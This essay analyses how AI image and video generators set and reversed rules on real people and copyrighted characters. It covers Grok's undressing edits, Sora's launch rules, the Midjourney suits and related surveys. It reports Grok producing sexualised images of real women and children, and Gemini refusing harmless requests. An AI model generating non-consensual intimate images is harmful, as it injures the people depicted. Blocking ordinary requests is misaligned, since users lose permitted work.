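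If two users ask Grok for a picture of the same actress, by name, in her underwear, the one who lives where such a picture is illegal is refused, while the one who lives where it is legal gets a picture he can post where her family and employer will see it. (X didn't explain whose location counts, but location blocks normally go by the user's.) Legal exposure can explain this difference, but harm to the actress can't, because it is the same in both cases.

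The ban on editing is better evidence of concern for the people depicted. If the company had cared only about the law, it could have limited that ban to certain countries too. But public anger and the risk that app stores would remove X would also explain a worldwide ban. X had a practical reason for one as well, because it couldn't know where the woman in an uploaded photo lived.

The ban on editing, like OpenAI's stricter rule for uploads, mostly protects private people, while celebrities and politicians get whatever protection local law requires. Allowing satire is the best reason for OpenAI's distinction, but it is a weak reason to allow pictures of public figures in their underwear. CCDH's examples included an image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, which made no obvious political point.

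A fairer argument for following local law is that countries disagree about what counts as indecent, and a company in California or Texas shouldn't impose the strictest standard on everyone. This is a good reason to follow local law on nudes of invented women, where the objection is mostly to seeing the image, but not on nudes of real women who never agreed to appear, because their objection doesn't depend on local standards of decency.

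### The written policy before and after

The software had a rule on undressing people before the usage policy did. The table compares the policy xAI (2025) put into force on 2 January 2025 with the one SpaceXSI has used since 14 August 2026.

| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and publicity | No violating a person's "privacy or their right to publicity" | The same, now with four examples |
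| Pornographic likenesses | A separate ban | The same words, now one of the four examples |
| Undressing | Nothing specific | No "undressing or nudifying real persons", and no altering their image to show them in "an intimate or sexual context" |
| Deception and reputation | No "defaming" and no misleading people about where images come from | Also no deceptive impersonation and no showing people in a "false light" |
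| Children | No "sexualization or exploitation of children" | No "sexualizing or exploiting children" |
| Local law | A general duty to comply with the law | Also no attempt to generate content that is illegal in "the relevant jurisdiction" |
| Getting round filters | No circumventing safeguards without permission | Also names jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and the removal of watermarks |
| Selling pictures | Nothing specific | No websites that sell pictures breaking the policy |

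The clause on undressing is older than the August version of the policy. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' terms, records it in a copy captured on 12 July 2026. The clause may have been added on 11 May, which another ConductAtlas entry, *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026), gives as the date of a policy update. It was probably missing when xAI made its case to the Canadian commissioner that spring, since the company cited its bans on exploiting children and on pornographic likenesses rather than this much more relevant clause.

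The older policy already prohibited much of what happened. It banned sexualised pictures of children, so the failure there was in enforcement, and that rule has hardly changed since. It also banned fake pictures of real women having sex. The new clause mainly adds pictures that stop short of pornography, such as the bikini and underwear edits that made up much of the episode. The old privacy rule might have covered those, but a user would have needed to know some privacy law to be sure.

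The clause doesn't mention consent, so it also bars a woman from undressing a photo of herself. The Canadian report accepts that checking consent may be impractical on a general social network.

Unlike the second restriction of 14 January, the clause has no geographic limit. A user who turns an actress's photo into an underwear picture breaks the policy even where the law allows it. But the clause does not commit the company to blocking anything, and it helps the company argue that anyone who makes such a picture is the one at fault.

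### What testers found afterwards

The block of 14 January was incomplete from the start. Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, found that Grok still readily edited photographs of real people into sexualised poses. Reuters also got sexualised images from Grok in later tests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone app was still undressing people after the change on X, although xAI told the Canadian commissioner it had extended the same protections to the app on 14 January.

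Removing existing pictures was slow too. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

In March X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner replied that nobody could judge this without knowing the original number. X also reported removing 126 abusive or non-consensual images after complaints from users in Canada. xAI had no reliable way to count such images on the standalone app. X's figure is almost useless as a measure of scale because it includes only images that someone reported and X agreed to remove.

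xAI later added better detection of requests to remove clothing, and stopped non-paying users from generating pictures in the app's main image section. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked, but they refused. In June the complaint was still unresolved, because they had not supplied that proof.

A later WIRED investigation, summarised by IBTimes UK, found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of famous women through public links to Grok's website. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts WIRED tried, while Gemini refused one and complied with another. But researchers told WIRED that undressing pictures of real people seemed to have become less common since January, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation. These complaints are fairly good evidence because those users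 had a strong motive to keep trying.

### The laws, and what each one covers

Laws on intimate images differ in whether they ban making an image or only publishing it, and in whether they apply to the user, the platform or the software maker. Several took effect during or after the Grok episode.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | No knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake | Whoever publishes it | 19 May 2025 |
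| US Take It Down Act, removal part | Remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms that carry users' content | 19 May 2026 |
| Minnesota's ban on nudifying services | No offering a service that lets users generate non-consensual sexual images | Apps and websites | 1 August 2026 |
| Offence of sharing, England and Wales | No sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to | Whoever shares or threatens | 31 January 2024 |
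| Offence of creating, England and Wales | No creating such an image of an adult, or requesting one | Whoever makes or requests it | 6 February 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content | Assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it and remove it swiftly | Platforms such as X | 17 March 2025 |
| EU AI Act, new prohibition | No AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and none without reasonable safeguards against it | Providers, and those who use AI systems professionally | 2 December 2026 |

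The Take It Down Act, the main American federal law on the subject, targets publication, so someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private doesn't commit an offence under it. The Act defines an intimate image by nudity, sexual fluids or explicit sexual conduct, and a fake counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real picture. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit or an obvious cartoon. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. Platforms had no duty under the Act to remove images within 48 hours during the episode, because that requirement took effect in May 2026.

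In January the Senate also passed the Defiance Act, a bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images. The bill still needed House approval, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*.

Minnesota's law targets the companies that supply the tools. They risk fines of up to $500,000 per violation, and xAI failed to get a court to block the law, as TechSpot reported in *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). By then xAI's own policy banned undressing real people. The case doesn't prove that the policy was insincere, since a company can forbid something and still object to the wording or penalties of a law against it. But it does suggest that xAI preferred policing its users to being liable under state law.

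The law in England and Wales covers more pictures. "Intimate" pictures there include those of a person whose breasts, buttocks or genitals are covered only by underwear, so a lingerie edit can be a crime, though it is less certain whether a swimwear edit can be. Creating an intimate picture of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence on 6 February, three weeks after the block on X. Before then, a user could be prosecuted for sharing such a picture, but there was no specific offence of requesting one.

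Ofcom can't prosecute users, but it is investigating whether X assessed the risk properly and did enough to keep illegal images off its network. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can't treat Grok's standalone app the same way. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act doesn't generally cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. The Act does apply if people can share the picture with other users of the service, or if it is pornographic, in which case the service must check ages. An underwear picture of a colleague could therefore fall within Ofcom's powers when @Grok posts it on X, but outside them when the app shows it only to the user.

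The investigation is still open. Ofcom used its own accounts to test X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and related complaints, after X corrected a fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no provisional finding against the company, and Ofcom has promised an update later in the year. In September Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

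The European Union's prohibition deals most directly with software design. EU legislators agreed in May to add it to the AI Act, whose existing bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The new ban covers apps built to undress people and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, so a provider can't rely on its usage policy alone. It applies to depictions of intimate body parts and explicit sexual activity, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit.

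Canada's privacy commissioner applied an older kind of law, PIPEDA, which governs how businesses handle personal information and generally requires express consent to use sensitive information. The commissioner found that a sexual deepfake counts as personal information about the person it appears to show, even though the body is invented. This approach comes closest to the principle of preventing harm to the depicted person, because it depends on her consent and covers private generation as well as publication. But the commissioner could only investigate and make recommendations in this case, so the companies could decline to suspend Grok Imagine.

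### Who made the picture?

X and xAI told the commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, because the user chooses the photo, writes the prompt and so decides how to use the person's image. This argument has some merit. A man who asks Grok to undress his colleague has wronged her, and he should not escape blame because the software produced the image.

But his responsibility doesn't remove the company's. The commissioner pointed out that X and xAI had built and hosted the tool and offered it to users as part of a business. They also chose which requests to block and what to do with the results. A pencil maker has no such control over a drawing, and Photoshop doesn't publish edited images under the victim's post.

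xAI also said that the @Grok account was "in many ways" like any other user account on X. This may help X, which can present itself as the host of someone else's post. It is an awkward argument for xAI, which runs the account. If @Grok is like any other user, the user who posted the picture was xAI.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for content that other people create, but it is much less clear that it covers pictures the service generates itself. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Fortune that liability for AI images was murky, and that laws on child sexual abuse material posed the largest potential risk. SpaceX has set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to IBTimes UK.

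Several suits will test these arguments. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over explicit pictures of her. xAI sued her in return, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. Belanger raised the possibility that victims could become bound by those terms just by asking Grok to delete a fake nude.

By the end of September, a federal judge in California had refused to pause a proposed class action by women against xAI or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A judge in California has also allowed women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes to remain anonymous, finding that they reasonably feared retaliation, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable. Another proposed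 class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI uses abusive pictures generated by Grok as training data.

On 18 November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed another suit in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok answered requests under her photo with pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one without her hijab. She argues that removing the hijab targeted her religious identity and was not "incidental to the sexualization". She also alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them only from her. The court has yet to test these claims.

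## Policy reversals over real people and copyrighted characters

xAI took 17 days to announce a block on Grok's undressing edits, with regulators, senators and victims all pressing it. Other companies have given way within a week, or held out against a much larger crowd. How quickly they moved depended a good deal on who was complaining and what the complainer could do to them.

### Google stops drawing people

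Google introduced pictures of people in Gemini at the start of February 2024 and withdrew them about three weeks later, after the software had drawn black and Asian soldiers in German wartime uniforms. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, blamed two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of ethnicities when a request did not specify ethnicity, such as one for football players, but had not accounted for requests where a range would be plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

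The soldiers in the pictures were invented, so no real person could complain of being depicted. The critics had no legal claim, but they had a large audience. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that those calling Google "woke" included Elon Musk, who already owned a rival AI company. Google's response was much broader than the fault, because it blocked all images of people for six months, even one of a vet with a dog. Google restored images of people in August 2024, at first only for paying subscribers.

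Concern for the brand best predicts Google's total pause. Raghavan called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong". The risk that false pictures of history might mislead schoolchildren would be a reason to stop only pictures of the past, and the pause also covered pictures of vets. But a careful company might also pause everything if it couldn't yet tell the bad requests from the good ones.

### The Ghibli pictures

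OpenAI faced a louder dispute in March 2025 and hardly changed its policy. Its new image generator was supposed to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but within days users were turning photos of their weddings and pets into Studio Ghibli-style images. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put a Ghibli-style portrait of himself on his X profile.

Many illustrators and fans objected, often quoting Hayao Miyazaki's description of computer-generated animation as "an insult to life itself". Miyazaki said this in 2016 about a demonstration of a writhing, zombie-like figure, not about ChatGPT. The studio did not sue. OpenAI responded by confirming that it allowed users to imitate the styles of studios. This left its rule for individual artists formally in place and let users keep making the pictures.

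Legal exposure predicts OpenAI's response much better than concern for artists' livelihoods does. If OpenAI had adopted its rule to protect those livelihoods, it should have applied the rule broadly when millions of people were imitating one small studio at once. But copyright doesn't protect a style, so the people who objected had little legal leverage, and the pictures were excellent publicity for OpenAI.

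### Sora's launch rules

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app needed rules on the same subjects as an image generator, and OpenAI revised most of those rules within three weeks.

| Subject of the video | Rule at launch | Who objected | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Studios and talent agencies | Owners decide, under something close to opt-in |
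| Dead public figures | Allowed | The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. and other families | Allowed unless the estate opts out |
| Living public figures | Blocked unless they opted in | Bryan Cranston, his union and the agencies | The same, with stronger filters |
| Private people | Only those who had registered their own likeness | Nobody prominent | From March 2026, also people in uploaded photos, if the user attested that they consented |

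These were some of the strictest rules OpenAI had written for living people. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not upload pictures containing a photorealistic person, and videos could show only real people who had recorded themselves for a feature called cameo and chosen to take part. OpenAI also added extra filters for any video with a real person in it. In tests on prompts written to break the rules, its filters missed 1.6 per cent of the nude or sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 4.0 per cent of those that didn't. The filters also blocked fewer harmless videos in the likeness group, so they weren't just blocking more of everything. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy based on preventing harm to the person depicted.

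The same safety report has no section on copyrighted characters. OpenAI had simply left it to their owners to object.

### Characters: from opt-out to something like opt-in

The app filled with videos that used other companies' characters. Cartoon Brew listed *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* among the sources, and MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* describes a video in which SpongeBob cooks illegal drugs. Cartoon Brew also reported that studios and talent agencies were warning clients to opt out and that legal experts predicted lawsuits.

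OpenAI announced a retreat four days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised character owners "more granular control" over their characters, including the power to forbid any use of them, and said the system would resemble the opt-in for likenesses. He also planned to share revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters, and wrote that many owners were excited about this "interactive fan fiction". Complaints continued. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, protested that infringing videos had "proliferated", and a Japanese trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop using their works without permission. MPR News reported that by late October OpenAI had promised to keep well-known characters off the public feed and take down existing videos.

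Opt-out had a rough precedent in American law, which lets sites such as YouTube avoid liability for what users upload if they remove infringing material when the owner sends a notice. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones* compared Sora with early YouTube, which a lawsuit pushed into checking every upload against digital fingerprints of protected works. But a fingerprint detects copies of a particular recording, and Sora generated a new SpongeBob each time. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that owners couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. Sora also did the copying itself, from only a sentence of instructions, whereas YouTube's users supply the clips.

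ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a copyright blog, suggested, less charitably, that OpenAI stages a controversial launch, enjoys the coverage and then backs down. The Ghibli pictures had brought the same kind of attention six months earlier. The sequence fits an honest misjudgement equally well, but not ignorance. Altman wrote that the company had spent "a lot of time discussing this before launch", so OpenAI knew about the problem when it chose opt-out. The prospect of being sued by Hollywood's studios explains the change better than anything OpenAI could have learned about harm in those four days.

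Altman also said OpenAI would work out its approach on Sora and then apply it consistently across its products. More than a year later, OpenAI's written rules for still images contain no opt-in for characters.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the other dead

OpenAI's block on public figures didn't cover the dead. Users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes (Michigan Public, 2025). Another video showed him wrestling Malcolm X. King's daughter Bernice called the use of his image "demeaning, disjointed", according to Fortune, and on 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him. Other estates could ask for the same.

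King's heirs were unusually well placed to complain. In a case they had brought over plastic busts of him, Georgia's supreme court ruled in 1982 that a person's right of publicity survives death. The heirs also have moral standing that technology companies are reluctant to challenge. Either would explain why OpenAI gave way, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda had begged people to stop sending her videos of her father, which she called "horrible slop". Her case is an example of offence that the viewer can't avoid, because strangers were sending her the videos.

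Harm to the depicted person is a less clear justification for the rule when that person is dead. Feinberg argued that it can still apply because some interests, including the interest in a good name, survive death, and lies about a dead person may damage them. If he is right, King already had this interest when Sora launched, 16 days before OpenAI paused videos depicting him.

OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. This policy restricts too much, because it gives the heirs of a segregationist governor a veto over satire about him, and it removed respectful classroom videos of King along with the racist ones. It also protects too few people, because the default stayed the same for everyone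 else, including a forgotten singer with no estate to speak for her. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, notes that Sora continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities after the change.

A ban on degrading videos of anyone would have addressed the complaint more precisely. But it would have been much harder to enforce than a list of names, because OpenAI would have had to decide what degrades a dead person.

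### Bryan Cranston's complaint

The dispute over Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, was about enforcement. Users had generated his face and voice although he had never opted in, and he alerted SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and the main talent agencies issued a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret and said that opt-in had been its policy from the start and that it had strengthened its safeguards.

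OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for the rule, which protected actors before any actor complained. Correcting the filter is weaker evidence of good motives, because a famous actor with a union and an agent can get a company to fix a faulty filter in three weeks, and OpenAI would have had to do so eventually to keep Hollywood's goodwill. Less famous actors faced less risk from typed prompts, because the model was unlikely to be able to reproduce their faces.

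OpenAI, the agencies and the union also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give every American a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness.

### The March 2026 safeguards and the end of Sora

The last change, a feature OpenAI described on 23 March 2026, let users make videos from photos of family and friends, which the launch rules had forbidden. Users had to attest that the people in the photo agreed.

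Those who had registered their own likeness kept much more control. They could see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. They could also turn on a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. OpenAI described no such controls for a friend in an uploaded photo, though it filtered those videos more strictly. The attestation deters careless users, but a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend will attest falsely. No complaint had prompted this change, so the most likely reason for it is that people wanted to make videos of their families.

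The arrangement had little time to be tested, because OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora, and the app shut on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to Sora's use of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, so the closure can be explained without any of the five principles.

### A licence for Darth Vader

In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year deal under which Sora could use more than 200 Disney characters, including Darth Vader. The terms Disney published also covered still images in ChatGPT. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. It would also show a selection of the Sora videos on its streaming service.

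A licensing deal with Disney is a very good test of the legal principle. A parent's request for Darth Vader at a birthday party and the resulting picture are the same before and after the deal, and only Disney's ability to sue changes. If a company allows the picture once Disney signs, its earlier restriction was based on the owner's rights.

The licence also excluded actors' likenesses and voices. It offered Luke Skywalker and Princess Leia only in animated or illustrated form, because Disney owns the characters but has no general right to license Mark Hamill's and Carrie Fisher's faces for this use. The contract respected both the actors' rights and the studio's, which are rarely so easy to tell apart.

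Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, reported one expert's view that the Disney deal made OpenAI "indispensable". The deal lasted a little over three months. The two companies wound down the partnership when OpenAI dropped Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), although ChatGPT's image generator was still running and could have used Disney's characters. The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) reported that the companies had never finalised the agreement and that no money had changed hands.

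### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal had meanwhile sued Midjourney in June 2025 for using their characters without permission, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Disney and Universal's complaint set Midjourney's pictures beside images from the studios' films. In one pair, reproduced in PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025), Midjourney's Yoda holds a blue lightsaber and the film's Yoda holds a green one. The generated picture doesn't match any frame of *Star Wars*, but the character is clearly Yoda.

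The *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing by Disney, Universal and Midjourney, sets out both sides' positions. The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement in two ways, by copying their works to train its models and by copying them again whenever it produces a character. As a fallback, they argue that Midjourney is responsible for infringement by its users.

Midjourney mainly defends its training as fair use. It says it used billions of pictures to teach its models how words relate to images, that this purpose is very different from selling films, and that no real market exists for licensing so much data. On outputs, it argues that users make the pictures, that the vast majority of more than a billion images have nothing to do with the studios, and that many of the rest are commentary or harmless fan art. It adds that the studios never sent it takedown notices and that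 their own staff use Midjourney.

Training an image generator on copyrighted work could be legal even if its outputs infringe copyright. An artist may learn to draw by studying Disney films and still have no right to sell Darth Vader posters. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use for the AI company Anthropic, but the authors in that case hadn't alleged that its chatbot reproduced their books. But Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that each picture differs from the original in its own way, so studios suing over outputs may have to argue over the pictures one at a time.

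Midjourney's point about its users is close to xAI's claim that users bear primary responsibility for Grok's pictures, and it has a similar weakness. A user who types only "Yoda" leaves Midjourney's model to generate the ears, the robe and the wrinkles.

### A filter that came and went

After the suit began, Midjourney launched a tool that turns its pictures into videos. The company had never blocked still pictures of the studios' characters, but by the studios' account, it at first refused to animate some of them, then dropped that restriction about two months later.

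Legal exposure explains why a company that Disney and Universal were suing would add such a filter, but it also seems like a reason to keep it. The company might still drop the filter because it could be used as evidence. The studios' case depends partly on whether Midjourney could have stopped its users, and they now cite the filter as proof that it could. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer no filter to a partial one. A simpler explanation is that the filter may have annoyed customers. Midjourney doesn't address the matter in its half of the filing.

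The damages may also threaten Midjourney less than they seem to. American law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, regardless of the number of copies. If a court awarded the maximum for 200 works (an invented number), Midjourney would owe $30 million, about a tenth of its 2024 revenue. An order to stop producing the characters would probably cost it more, because it would have to filter every request or retrain its models.

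### What the courts have decided

No court had ruled on Midjourney's fair use defence by mid-October 2026, and the rulings so far concern evidence. In June a magistrate judge refused to make the studios reveal the prompts that their lawyers had tried and left out of the complaint. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, worries that this makes it harder to assess how much effort an infringing picture takes. A company seems more culpable if its generator produces Yoda on the first attempt than if it takes five hundred. But the lawyers' failed attempts would be poor evidence of that effort anyway. The judge noted that subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works, and the parties were agreeing on how to sample them.

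The judge also ordered the studios to hand over documents showing where they had approved AI pictures of their characters for the public, because these are relevant to market harm. Licences can therefore also serve as evidence. If a company was willing to pay to use Darth Vader, the studio can more easily show that free pictures of him cost it money, though a deal that collapsed before anyone paid is weaker evidence.

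In July Midjourney asked the court for judgment on the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from March that limited when internet providers are liable for what their customers copy. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported that the motion was still pending, and that Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models. Even if Midjourney wins its motion, the claims that it copied the works itself will remain.

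The studios have done better against MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo service generates pictures and videos. On 22 May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their suit. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that the characters were distinctive enough for copyright and that Hailuo readily produced them. MiniMax had also used the studios' superheroes in its advertisements, which was enough to support a claim that it encouraged users to infringe. The ruling only lets the case continue, but it suggests that a generator's marketing can matter as much as its filters.

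### Why a character may outrank a face

Sora protected living people by default before it protected SpongeBob, which contradicts the simplest version of the complaint that studios come first. The complaint has more force elsewhere. In Sony AI's test, OpenAI's image generator refused unnamed superheroes and villains far more often than unnamed celebrities. People harmed by Grok's images waited longer for an incomplete block than the studios waited for Altman's promise, and no company has yet stopped imitations of illustrators' styles. Ranking these cases by harm would nearly reverse the order, because a sexual picture can ruin someone's life and a cheap imitation can take an illustrator's income, while a picture of Darth Vader at a party costs Disney very little.

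The best reply to the charge that companies are favouring the rich is that studios hold clear rights that a court will enforce. A company can look up who owns Darth Vader and get one answer that covers every picture of him. When a picture shows a stranger, the company doesn't know who she is or whether she agreed, and her rights vary from state to state. Nobody owns a style, and most artists should be glad of that, since they all learned from someone. On this view, companies are following the law, which is most definite about characters.

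The reply is convincing about style, because a rule that let one illustrator own soft watercolour skies would harm other illustrators more than OpenAI. For faces, it only explains the difference in treatment without justifying it. Sora's launch rules blocked all real people except those who had registered, which shows that a company can require consent without first knowing who everyone is. That would be too strict for a general image editor, which has to let people crop their holiday photos, but a company could apply it to sexual or degrading edits with little effect on anyone else.

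Clear rights also benefit large studios more than small creators. The creator of a small web comic owns her hero on the same terms as Disney owns Vader. To claim those fixed damages of up to $150,000, however, she generally has to have registered the work before the copying began, which studios do routinely and many illustrators don't. Altman promised to "apply the same standard towards everyone", but OpenAI's later commitment was about well-known characters, and a filter can't block characters it can't recognise.

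## What surveys find people think should be allowed

The studios, heirs and regulators who got companies to change their rules could sue, fine or embarrass those companies. Most people can't, but researchers have surveyed thousands of them about AI-made pictures and what image generators should be allowed to produce.

Surveys easily find a majority against a fake nude of a colleague, but it is harder to tell how much people object to its sexual content, its realism, her lack of consent or the chance that it ends up online. To separate these factors, researchers use vignettes, short invented cases in which they change a detail and see how much people's judgements change.

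### Polls during the Grok episode

YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 American adults whether "publicly available AI tools" should be allowed to do 15 things. The poll ran on 8–10 January, a few days before X announced its block on undressing edits. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* reports a British poll from the same period, and The New World's *Rats in a sack the public want Elon Musk's nudifying app stopped* gives some of that poll's exact figures.

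| What the AI tool would do | US: allow | US: don't allow | UK: don't allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give medical information without a diagnosis | 27% | 54% | Not reported |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 18% | 63% | 72% |
| Generate "undressed" images of real adults, such as in bikinis, without nudity | 9% | 80% | 87% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 6% | 84% | At least 92% |
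| Generate explicit content of real adults without their consent | 4% | 89% | 96% |
| Generate "undressed" images of children, without nudity | 4% | 90% | 96% |
| Generate explicit content of children | 2% | 92% | 97% |

The bikini figure is the most useful for testing the five principles, because offence is unlikely to explain why 80 per cent of Americans oppose such pictures. Concern for the person in the picture is a better explanation, though that week's news had primed people to think of Grok's victims. Democrats (83 per cent) and Republicans (80 per cent) opposed the pictures at similar rates. More men (14 per cent) than women (5 per cent) would allow them.

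The question doesn't mention consent, however. Read literally, it also covers a woman using an AI tool to see how a swimsuit might look on her. Most respondents probably assumed that someone else was making the picture against her wishes, but we can't confirm that from the poll. In both countries, opposition was nine points higher for explicit content made without consent. That question involved more nudity and also mentioned consent, so we can't tell which accounts for the difference.

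Part of the opposition to realistic pictures of public figures is also a general wish for AI to do less, rather than a judgement about likenesses. Among the Americans surveyed, 63 per cent were against such pictures, but 54 per cent would also stop AI tools from giving out medical information, which chatbots routinely do, and 49 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

### Sex, sharing and the person depicted

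In *Violation of my body*, Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the US to imagine deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. The vignettes varied in what the deepfake showed, who made it and why. Respondents strongly opposed making the deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who merely sought them out.

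Larger surveys have found a similar pattern. In mid-2023, 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Mexico, Poland and South Korea, rated whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a pornographic deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than watching one. Scores for celebrity and ordinary victims differed by only 0.03 points, both for watching such a video and for paying someone to make it.

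Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, gave 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US vignettes about sexual deepfakes. Respondents condemned the practice overall, but they judged deepfakes of an intimate partner to be more unacceptable than those of a celebrity. They also judged images made for the maker's own use less harshly than images meant for distribution.

These results on celebrities are compatible. An "ordinary person" could be a stranger, whereas someone who makes a fake nude of his girlfriend also betrays her trust. The relationship between maker and victim may therefore matter more than fame. If so, there is little public support for rules that give private women more protection from sexual images than famous women.

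An experiment from November 2024 seems at first to contradict the finding on sharing. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia one AI-generated nude of an invented person and asked them to imagine that someone had used an app to "undress" a photo from social media. Participants then rated the harm to the victim from 1 to 5. For female victims, the average ratings were almost the same for creating the picture (4.17) and sharing it (4.22). Male participants saw less harm than female participants did, and that gap was about five times as large.

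But every participant also read in the instructions that the picture had been posted on the victim's own social network, so participants may have included the effects of publication when they rated the harm of creation. The experiment suggests that people don't regard making the picture as harmless, but it doesn't show that they would judge a private fake as severely as a public one.

### Consent and realism

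Respondents in Brigham and colleagues' survey most often gave lack of consent as the reason for their objections. But every vignette described a deepfake made without consent, so the survey couldn't measure how far opinion would shift if the person had agreed. People are also sometimes wrong about what influences their own judgements.

A better test would show different groups either a portrait or a nude, and tell them whether the woman had agreed to it. If people care mainly about consent, they should accept the nude she agreed to almost as readily as the portrait, whereas they should still object to that nude if their concern is sexual content.

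The closest thing to such a test comes from OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants supported erotica for consenting adults. Those adults are the users who ask for it, and erotica needn't depict a real person. The result suggests that many people don't object to sexual content as such. Together with Brigham and colleagues' findings, it suggests that people find an image much worse for being sexual if the person in it hasn't consented, but that sexual content matters far less to them if nobody's consent is missing.

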